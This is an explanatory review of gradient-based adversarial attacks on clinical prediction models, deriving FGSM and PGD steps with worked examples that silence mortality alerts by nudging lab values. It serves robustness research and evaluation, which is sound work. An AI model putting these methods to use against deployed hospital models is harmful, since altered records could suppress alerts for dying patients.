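# Gradient-based adversarial examples for clinical prediction models

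## Clinical prediction models, losses and input gradients

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability or time of an outcome such as death in hospital. Small, deliberate changes to the record can make the model fail, and its loss function can be used to find these changes.

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data on 19 vital signs and laboratory values. The data came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. The network's AUROC was 0.909, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor about 91% of the time. Sun and colleagues then altered the record of one patient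 whose death the network had correctly predicted. They mainly changed arterial carbon dioxide, which generally went down, and creatinine and sodium, which generally went up, and left most other entries alone. The prediction switched to survival. If a hospital had tied an alert to this model, the alert would have disappeared even though the patient's condition was the same. Higher creatinine usually indicates worse kidney function, so this change would make the patient look sicker to a doctor while lowering the network's predicted risk.

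The altered record is an adversarial example: an input altered within a stated limit so that the model's prediction becomes wrong. Write x for the original record as a list of numbers, y for the true outcome, f for the model's decision and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered record and the original. The usual definition, which Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, repeat in their review of 53 studies, then has two conditions:

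‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, measured by a chosen norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Without a budget the definition would be trivial, because entering another patient's values can change the prediction. The definition also keeps y fixed, which assumes that the altered record still represents a patient with the same outcome.

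Random measurement noise has no preferred direction, so its effects on the prediction tend to cancel instead of adding up as those of an adversarial perturbation do. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data before the model exists, whereas an adversarial example leaves the trained model untouched. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used poisoning to plant a hidden trigger in a mortality model.

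### From features to a decision

Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum z is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a logit of 0 means a risk of 50%. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with many layers of computation, but it also produces a logit and converts it to a probability. Logistic regression can perform nearly as well as other models in this field. *Machine learning-based prediction of in-hospital mortality using admission laboratory data* compared four kinds of model that predicted death within 14 days from age, sex and 21 blood tests. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.936, and the best of the others reached 0.942.

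A clinical prediction model should also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk of death actually die (Eniolade, 2026, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*). AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk.

Clinical systems usually turn the probability into an alert by flagging every patient at or above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer patients but produces more false alerts. The network of Sun and colleagues chose the likelier of two classes, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50%. It flagged 81% of the patients who died, but only 41% of the patients it flagged died. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* reports a similar trade-off. Using the highest of five predictions for each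 patient raised sensitivity above 90%, but with a false alert rate of roughly 3 to 1.

The threshold matters for attacks because a small change in predicted risk can switch an alert on or off. For example, an invented model might have three inputs, each measured in standard deviations from the average patient: creatinine (weight 0.8), lactate (0.6) and systolic blood pressure (−0.5). Its constant is −3.0 and its alert threshold is 30%. A patient with values of +1.5, +1.0 and −0.8 has a logit of −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.8, which gives a risk of 31% and triggers an alert. Lowering creatinine and lactate by a tenth of a standard deviation each, and raising blood pressure by the same amount, reduces the logit to −0.99 and the risk to 27%, which removes the alert. For a patient at 88% risk, removing the alert would take shifts of about one and a half standard deviations in all three inputs.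 The share of patients whose prediction an attack can flip therefore depends heavily on how many of them are near the threshold.

### The loss and its two gradients

An attacker who looked only at the alert would learn little from a tiny change, because the alert is either on or off and nearly always stays as it is. The loss varies smoothly. For a yes-or-no outcome the standard choice, and the one Sun and colleagues trained with, is cross-entropy:

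L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For a patient who died, y = 1, so only the first term remains and the loss is −log p. The loss is 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% risk of death, 1.17 at 31% and 4.61 at 1%. Cross-entropy increases as the model gives less probability to the true outcome, and it grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty.

Backpropagation computes two different gradients from this formula. Training keeps the patient's record fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to move them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each patient feature, to change the record in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, presents the attack as this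 reversal of training.

In logistic regression, both gradients follow from the chain rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y. Multiplying it by the features x gives the weight gradient, (p − y)x, and multiplying it by the weights w gives the input gradient, (p − y)w. If the invented patient at 31% risk later died, p − y is 0.31 − 1 = −0.69.

| Feature | Patient's value | Model's weight | Weight gradient | Input gradient |
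|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | +1.5 | +0.8 | −1.03 | −0.55 |
| Lactate | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| Systolic blood pressure | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.55 | +0.34 |

A training step changes the weights in the direction opposite to the weight gradient. Here it would increase the weight on creatinine, so that the model gave this patient a higher risk next time. An attack changes the inputs along the input gradient, lowering creatinine and lactate and raising blood pressure, the same changes that silenced the alert. How far to move is a separate choice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, keeps only the signs in the last column and discards the magnitudes.

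The input gradient has the same meaning in a neural network as in logistic regression, but it is less convenient to work with. It has one entry for every value in the record, so 19 hourly measurements over 48 hours give 912 entries. It also describes the slope only at the current record, so the best direction can change after even a small change to the record, whereas in logistic regression it stays the same.

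The formula also requires y, which nobody knows while the patient is still in the ward. An attacker can use the model's current prediction instead and change the input to move the output away from it. Sun and colleagues also started from the network's predicted label, although they attacked only patients it had classified correctly.

### Feature scales

A change of 0.1 means nothing until one knows the units. Sodium in millimoles per litre and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre have very different ranges, so developers usually rescale features before training, in one of two ways. Standardisation subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

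x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Min–max scaling places each value between the lowest and the highest in the data:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose sodium in a dataset has a mean of 138 mmol/L, a standard deviation of 5 and a range of 118 to 158. A reading of 148 becomes +2.0 under standardisation and 0.75 under min–max scaling. A perturbation of 0.1 is then 0.5 mmol/L on the standardised scale and 4 mmol/L on the min–max scale, which is eight times as large. Two papers that both report an attack with ε = 0.1 may therefore have tested perturbations of very different sizes.

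The scale also changes the gradient. The derivative with respect to a standardised feature equals the derivative with respect to the raw feature times the raw feature's standard deviation. Changing the scaling can therefore change how laboratory tests rank by the model's sensitivity to them, even when its predictions stay the same. With min–max scaling, one mistyped value can also stretch the range and squeeze all the others together. Sun and colleagues replaced values far outside the middle half of each feature's distribution before applying min–max scaling.

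Standardising the inputs in code can unintentionally change the size of a perturbation. Inkawhich's code standardises images before they enter the network, but it converts them back to their original 0-to-1 scale before adding the perturbation, then standardises them again. If it had added the perturbation to the standardised images, an ε of 0.3 would have changed each pixel by only about 0.09 on the original scale.

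### Goals and access

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong prediction, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. These goals differ when a model chooses among several diagnoses, but they are the same when it predicts only death or survival, because each patient then has only one possible wrong prediction. Attacks on such a model can still differ in direction, making either an at-risk patient appear safe or a safe patient appear at risk. These two errors have different clinical consequences, so a single success rate that pools them leaves out an important difference.

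An attacker's access to the model determines whether they can compute the input gradient directly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can do so. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit records and read the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places grey-box attacks in between, for example when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justifies them as a test against the worst case. Hospital staff usually have only black-box access, according to *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

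An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target model can train a surrogate, a differentiable model that imitates the target, compute gradients on the surrogate, and try the resulting records on the target. Some black-box methods use no gradients and instead search by querying the target repeatedly. *MedAttacker* (2021), a black-box attack on health-risk models, achieved 73% of a white-box attack's success rate on heart failure data and 81% on kidney disease data.

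Running such a test no longer takes much expertise. Eniolade gave AI agents a written specification, but no code, for an audit that included FGSM through a surrogate model. The agents audited breast cancer models and models of intensive-care mortality built on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of its runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively.

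### A short history

Attacks of this kind predate the term "adversarial examples"; NIST notes work from 2004 on evading linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after they found barely visible changes that made image classifiers fail. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1 but fell to 0% under adversarial changes of about 0.06, and some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on other data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed these failures to the networks' nearly linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large one, and derived FGSM from that explanation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,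 combined attack and defence in one problem, in which an inner search finds the perturbation that raises the loss most and an outer search finds weights that keep even this loss low. For the inner search they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps and returns to the permitted set after each. The MIMIC-III attack on health records followed in 2018. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) then cut a model's area under the precision–recall curve, a summary of how well it finds a rare outcome without false alarms, from 0.5 to 0.08. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought the problem to the general readership of the journal *Science* in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. Most medical work has still been on images. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, image diagnosis accounts for 41% of the studies and disease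 risk prediction for 2%.

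## How one normalised gradient step is derived

The input gradient gives the slope of the loss for each feature in a patient's record, but it does not determine how to divide a limited budget of change among the features. To choose the division, an attacker uses a linear approximation of the loss around the record and finds the perturbation within the budget that increases this approximation most. That perturbation depends on the norm used to measure the budget.

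### Three limits and three steps

Write g for the input gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each of the n features. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,  where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot change L(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

With an ℓ∞ limit, no single feature may change by more than ε. The features do not compete for the budget, so each should move the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

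δ = ε · sign(g)

This is FGSM, and Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in the same way. Only a feature whose slope is exactly zero stays put.

With an ℓ2 limit, the Euclidean length of δ may not exceed ε. The product g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest when δ points the same way as g, so the best step keeps the gradient's direction and rescales its length to ε:

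δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this step, the fast gradient method, to train text classifiers. Their formula has a minus sign because their g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer, and that log-probability falls as the loss rises. Teng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes With Knowledge Graphs*, applied the method to clinical text. They trained a model to assign diagnosis codes to MIMIC-III notes and perturbed the lists of numbers that represent the words.

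With an ℓ1 limit, the absolute changes can add up to at most ε, so changing one feature leaves less for the others. One unit of change in feature i raises the approximated loss by |gᵢ|. The attacker therefore raises it most by changing only the feature with the largest |gᵢ|, moving it by ε · sign(gᵢ). If several features tie for the largest |gᵢ|, any split of ε among them works equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

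| Limit on the perturbation | Best step | Rise in the approximated loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε on the steepest feature only | ε‖g‖∞ |

The norm in the last column is the dual norm of the one in the first. It is defined as the largest value that g·δ can reach when δ has size 1. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. In general the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) obtains all three steps from one formula:

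δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0, so differences in slope matter less and, in the limit, every feature moves by ε. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and, in the limit, only the feature with the steepest slope moves.

These steps maximise the approximation, not the loss itself. For a smooth loss, the difference is small when ε is small. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps miss the true maximum by an amount of order ε², so halving a small ε cuts the bound on the shortfall to about a quarter.

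### A worked example with four features

Suppose a logistic regression predicts death in hospital from age, lactate, creatinine and systolic blood pressure, all standardised. The weights are 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, and the constant is −2. One patient is one standard deviation above average in age and lactate, half a standard deviation above in creatinine and half below in blood pressure. The logit is −2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.2 = −0.15, which gives a risk of 0.463. The patient later died, so y = 1 and the input gradient is (0.463 − 1)w, or −0.537 times the weights. With a budget of ε = 0.2, the three steps are as follows.

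| | Age | Lactate | Creatinine | Systolic pressure | Fall in logit | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.27 | +0.21 | | |
| ℓ∞ step | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.46 | 0.352 |
| ℓ2 step | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.08 | +0.07 | 0.24 | 0.404 |
| ℓ1 step | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.423 |

If the hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk is 0.40 or more, only the ℓ∞ step lowers the risk enough to prevent the alert. That step also lowers the patient's recorded age, which an attacker who can alter only laboratory results could not do.

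The logit falls by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is 0.2 × 2.3 for ℓ∞, 0.2 × 1.19 for ℓ2 and 0.2 × 0.8 for ℓ1. The ℓ∞ step raises the loss from 0.771 to 1.044, an increase of 0.273. The straight-line approximation gives only 0.247 because cross-entropy curves upward. Even so, no other perturbation within the limit would raise the loss more, because the loss of a logistic regression depends on the record only through the logit, which is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point with a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after a sign step with ε = 0.25.

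In a logistic regression, the sign step is also the same for every patient with the same outcome. Here it lowers the logit by 0.46 for each patient who died and raises it by 0.46 for each survivor. The alerts it would remove are those for patients who died and whose logits were less than 0.46 above the threshold, so they can be counted without running the attack. The step also moves the two groups' logits 0.92 closer together, which lowers the AUROC.

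The loss in AUROC depends on the budget and the feature scales. Eniolade scored models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means FGSM removed all the AUROC it could. A logistic regression for breast cancer scored 0.004 with ε = 0.15, and one for intensive-care mortality scored 0.767 with ε = 0.05. Eniolade attributes the gap to scale, because only the mortality model's budget was in standardised units. The two scores therefore don't show that the mortality model is more robust.

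Researchers disagree about how much the changing slope of a neural network matters. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found that the straight-line term dominated in their experiments on image classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are linear in pieces, with a different slope on each piece. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. Both findings can hold if the slope changes little between neighbouring pieces, which a count of pieces does not measure. Either way, an attacker can take several smaller steps and recompute the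 gradient at each one.

### Why equal budgets are not equally strong

If the absolute changes add up to at most 0.2, their Euclidean length is also at most 0.2, and if the length is at most 0.2, no single change can exceed 0.2. The ℓ2 limit therefore allows every perturbation that the ℓ1 limit allows, and the ℓ∞ limit allows every perturbation that the ℓ2 limit allows. This explains the order of the three results in the example. At the same ε, the best ℓ∞ attack on any model is at least as strong as the best ℓ2 attack, which is at least as strong as the best ℓ1 attack. In the example, the sign step has a Euclidean length of 0.4, twice the ℓ2 limit, and a total absolute change of 0.8, four times the ℓ1 limit.

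One correction is to enlarge the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) multiplies ε by √n for ℓ2 and by n for ℓ1, which makes each budget just large enough to move all n features by ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same scaling. With four features, the budgets become 0.4 and 0.8, and the patient's risk falls to 0.349 under ℓ2 and 0.312 under ℓ1. All three attacks then silence the alert, and the ℓ1 attack goes from weakest to strongest. This reversal is general too, because the enlarged ℓ2 budget allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ limit allows, and the enlarged ℓ1 budget allows every perturbation that the enlarged ℓ2 budget allows.

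Researchers often choose the budgets separately instead. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested classifiers of small colour images with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. For those images, which have 3,072 values each, the scaling rule would have given about 1.7 for ℓ2 and 92 for ℓ1. Neither method makes the attacks equivalent, because a slight change to every measurement in a patient's record is different from a large change to one.

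*Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation* (2021) perturbs patient records for mortality prediction under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, so no entry changes by more than that amount. Sun and colleagues instead penalised the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation to keep the number of changed entries small. They reasoned that altering many entries at once could make the record describe a different illness, for example by adding hypertension and heart failure for a patient who had neither.

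### Why the step ignores the gradient's length

All three steps use the gradient only to decide which features to change and in what proportion, while the budget alone determines how far the record moves. Adding a multiple of the raw gradient, δ = εg, would be simpler, but the size of the perturbation would then depend on how wrong the model already is.

In logistic regression the gradient is proportional to p − y, which is close to zero when the model is confidently right. For a second patient who died, the four-feature model had predicted a risk of 0.99, so p − y is −0.01, compared with −0.537 for the first patient. With ε = 0.2, the raw step lowers the first patient's logit by 0.15 and the second patient's by 0.003. The sign step lowers both by 0.46, so it tests both patients equally. The second patient's risk still drops only to 0.984, which is far too small a change to stop the alert.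 The raw step would barely perturb the patients whom the model classified most confidently and correctly, which would make the model look more robust than it is. The largest steps would go to patients whom the model had already badly misclassified.

Maini and colleagues give the same reason for normalising, which is that gradients at the original inputs are usually too small for efficient progress. The formula in Potter, Maxenti and Everett (2023), *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization*, does not normalise. It takes K steps, each adding α = ε/K times the raw gradient, and limits each feature's total change to ε. The paper describes FGSM as the case K = 1, but the formula matches FGSM only if every entry of the gradient is at least 1 in absolute value. In the four-feature example, the largest entry is 0.43, and the printed formula would lower the first patient's risk to 0.425,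 whereas FGSM lowers it to 0.352. More steps alone would not close the gap, because the steps add up to at most ε times the largest gradient met along the way. The printed equation may simply omit the sign function by mistake, but implementing it as printed would produce a weaker attack than the name suggests.

Normalisation also makes the step independent of whether the software sums or averages the loss over a batch of patients. Software often averages it, which in a batch of 64 makes each patient's gradient 64 times smaller than summing would. This doesn't change the gradient's sign, or the ℓ2 step if the code divides each patient's gradient by its own length. Dividing by the length of the whole batch's gradient would instead make the 64 patients share one budget.

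Rescaling cannot help when the computed gradient is exactly zero. In the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17. For a patient who died, p − y is then 0, so the sign step leaves the input unchanged and the ℓ2 step divides by zero. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that multiplying a classifier's logits by a large constant can produce this failure without changing any of its decisions.

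Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found an image classifier whose input gradients were zero in almost every entry. PGD barely reduced its accuracy, but reduced it much further after they divided the logits by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged. A well-calibrated mortality model should rarely have this problem, since a logit of 17 means about a one in 24 million chance of survival. An overconfident network might, and its apparent robustness would then come from rounding.

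### How the number of features adds up

A small step can have only a limited effect on a model with four features, but clinical models often have many more. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) included linear models among the baselines for four prediction tasks on MIMIC-III, including risk of death. A linear model cannot use a time series directly, so its developers must first summarise each measurement. If they describe 17 measurements by six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, over seven parts of the stay, the model has 17 × 6 × 7 = 714 features.

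Suppose the weights of such a model have a mean absolute value of 0.05. A sign step with ε = 0.1 changes the logit by

ε × mean absolute weight × number of features = 0.1 × 0.05 × 714 = 3.57

Each feature moves by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and contributes very little to the result. Together, these changes lower the logit from 2.20 to −1.37 for a patient who died, reducing the predicted risk from 0.90 to 0.20.

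Random changes of the same size affect the logit far less than the attack does. If every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05 and each of the 714 features moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the logit typically changes by only 0.13, about 27 times (the square root of 714) less than under the attack. Miyato and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically, noting that a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient when there are many inputs.

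The choice of norm also matters more here. In the same model, an ℓ2 step with ε = 0.1 changes the logit by 0.13, and an ℓ1 step changes it by 0.005. Multiplying the ℓ2 budget by √n and the ℓ1 budget by n raises both changes to 3.57, but the ℓ1 attack would then move one feature by 71 standard deviations. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* avoids this by capping each feature at its highest or lowest value and applying the rest of the budget to the feature with the next steepest gradient.

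Doubling the number of features would double the effect of a sign step if the weights stayed the same size, but they usually shrink as features are added. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that developers start a network's training with weights of typical size 1/√n, so that the total signal does not grow with the number of inputs. The effect of a sign step then grows with n × 1/√n = √n, so four times as many features double it. They proved this for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments on images, the pattern persisted after training, though regularisation that penalised steep gradients weakened it and eventually removed it. For 714 inputs, 1/√n is 0.037, not far from the 0.05 in the example.

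The figure of 3.57 also depends on the attacker being able to set all 714 features independently. But many of them summarise the same measurements, so a sign step could push the minimum of a series above its maximum, which would not happen in a real record.

### Which loss to attack

Cross-entropy is the usual target, but it works poorly on confident predictions, so some researchers attack the logits directly. The logit margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit among the other classes. The prediction becomes wrong when the margin drops below zero.

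For a model that predicts only death or survival, choosing between cross-entropy and the margin hardly affects a normalised step. The margin is the log-odds of death, z, for a patient who died and −z for a survivor. The gradient of cross-entropy is p − y times the gradient of z, where p is the predicted probability of death and y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor. Normalisation removes the size of p − y and keeps its sign, so raising cross-entropy gives the same step as lowering the margin. The margin helps only when p − y has rounded to zero, because the cross-entropy gradient is then zero too.

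With three or more classes, the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin point in different directions, because cross-entropy mixes the gradients of all the logits according to their probabilities, while the margin uses only the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring other class. Croce and Hein compared the two losses on 43 image classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Under the most effective of their standard PGD versions, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin, so an evaluation that used only cross-entropy would have overstated robustness by more than four percentage points. They also proposed a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that multiplying the logits by a constant has no effect. This loss could be used for a model that chooses among several diagnoses, but not for one with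 two outcomes, which has no third logit.

The margin has another advantage when an attack weighs its success against the size of the change. Sun and colleagues set no fixed budget. They minimised

max(z_current − z_target, −κ) + λ‖δ‖₁

where z_current is the logit of the class the network predicted at first and z_target that of the opposite class. The first term falls as the prediction approaches the flip, and κ, usually 0, sets how far past the flip the attack should go. The second term charges λ for each unit of change. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets to zero any change smaller than λ, so most of the record stays as it was. With cross-entropy, the pull towards a flip would nearly vanish for confident predictions while the charge stayed the same, and the attack could stall at the original record.

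Survival models predict when an event will happen, so an attack on one has to specify which error it seeks. Potter and colleagues used a model in which each patient has a constant hazard h, the rate of death per unit of time. The average predicted survival time is 1/h. For a patient who died at time t, the loss is ht − log h. For a patient last known to be alive at time t, whom statisticians call censored, the loss is ht. Differentiating with respect to log h gives a factor that plays the part of p − y:

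ht − 1 for a patient who died,  ht for a censored patient

Suppose the model gives a hazard of 0.1 per month, which means an average survival of ten months. If the patient died after four months, the factor is −0.6 and the attack lowers the hazard, which moves the predicted death even later. If the patient died after 25 months, the factor is +1.5 and the attack raises the hazard. For a censored patient the factor is always positive, so the attack makes the prediction more pessimistic. The raw gradient vanishes when a patient dies exactly at the predicted average time, as it does for a classifier that is confident and correct.

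Potter and colleagues added a ranking loss, which penalises the model when it does not give a patient who died early a higher probability of death by that time than a patient who lived longer. This loss is a smooth substitute for the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly. Its gradient for one patient depends on the other patients in the batch, so an attacker who has only one record cannot compute it.

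An attack can distort predicted survival times without changing how patients are ranked. If log h is a weighted sum of the features, a sign step that raises every patient's hazard multiplies all the hazards by the same factor. Every predicted survival time shrinks, but the order of the patients and the concordance index stay the same. To change the order, the attack has to shift log h in different directions or by different amounts for different patients. *SurvAttack* (2024), a black-box method for survival models built on health records, targets both the ranking and the predicted times.

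## Step size, number of steps and projection

FGSM uses a single gradient, but if features interact, the best direction can change before the perturbation reaches its size limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of several shorter steps. How much this strengthens the attack depends on the length and number of the steps and the shape of the model.

### The algorithm

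With an ℓ∞ limit, Mądry and colleagues write one step as

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(gₖ) ]

Here gₖ is the input gradient at the current record xₖ, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which replaces a record outside the permitted set with the nearest record inside it. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original record, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current record.
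3. Take a normalised step of length α that raises the loss. Under an ℓ2 limit the step is α · g / ‖g‖₂ instead of α · sign(g).
4. If the new record lies outside the permitted set, project it back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps, then return the record that gave the highest loss along the way.

The simplest versions return the final record instead, which can waste a better one because a step may overshoot and lower the loss.

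The projection measures each change from the original record, not from the previous step. Under an ℓ∞ limit it cuts every change back to the range from −ε to +ε:

δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

Under an ℓ2 limit it shrinks all the changes by the same factor if their Euclidean length exceeds ε:

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

Suppose ε is 0.3 and an attack has changed a patient's creatinine, sodium and lactate by +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 standard deviations. The ℓ∞ projection reduces the creatinine change to +0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The Euclidean length of the three changes is 0.46, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies each by 0.65, giving +0.26, −0.07 and +0.13. Constrained versions of PGD also exclude impossible records from the permitted set.

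### A path that turns

An invented model with two standardised features, z₁ and z₂, illustrates how the extra gradients can help. Its logit is 4·z₁·z₂, so the predicted risk is high when both features are above average or both are below. One patient has z₁ = 0.1 and z₂ = −0.2, which give a logit of −0.08. The patient survived, so the attack tries to raise the logit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, z₁ can range from −0.2 to 0.4 and z₂ from −0.5 to 0.1.

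The gradient of the logit is (4z₂, 4z₁), which is (−0.8, +0.4) at the start. FGSM lowers z₁ by 0.3 and raises z₂ by 0.3, arriving at (−0.2, 0.1), where the logit is again −0.08. Both features have changed sign, so their product is still negative. The attack has used its entire budget without raising the logit, whereas steps of 0.1 would raise it.

| Step | Change in z₁ | Change in z₂ | Record | Logit |
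|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.08 |
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | (0.0, −0.1) | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 (projection) | −0.1 | (−0.2, −0.3) | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 (projection) | −0.1 | (−0.2, −0.4) | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0 (projection) | −0.1 | (−0.2, −0.5) | 0.40 |

Once z₁ drops to zero, raising z₂ no longer increases the predicted risk, so the attack lowers z₂ from the third step on. After six steps, the logit reaches 0.40, the highest value for any permitted record, and the predicted risk has risen from 48% to 60%.

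### Choosing the step size

A common choice is α = ε/K, which divides the budget evenly among the steps. *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation* used it for logistic regression on MIMIC-III, with ε = 0.1 and 20 steps of 0.005. If the attack starts at the original record, K steps of this length cannot change a feature by more than ε, so the projection has no effect.

The drawback is that a feature can reach its limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. In the interaction example, the first three rows after the start show three steps of ε/K, and the attack stops at 0.16 because z₂ has gone up and come back down. More, smaller steps of ε/K help little, because z₂ still rises by at least 0.1 before z₁ reaches zero, and the remaining steps can lower it only to −0.3, where the logit is 0.24.

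The ratio αK/ε gives the total distance a feature could travel as a multiple of its budget. At a ratio of 1, a feature can reach the edge of its budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used that ratio in a test on classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot. Other attacks use a higher ratio. Examples are the default settings in Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, and the settings in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), which attacked models that predict loan defaults.

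| Attack | ε | α | K | αK/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation* | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 1 |
| Mahmood and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.00155 | 20 | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues, colour images | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Torchattacks defaults | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.01 | 40 | 4 |

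These settings can change how robust a model appears. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a group of image classifiers that had kept 48% accuracy in its developers' own test. Tripling the step size alone reduced that to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when the 250-step attack was repeated three times. The classifiers and the budget were the same throughout.

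Extra steps stop increasing the loss after a certain point. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD against robust image classifiers, with fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest step sizes, and those did not reach a higher final loss. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

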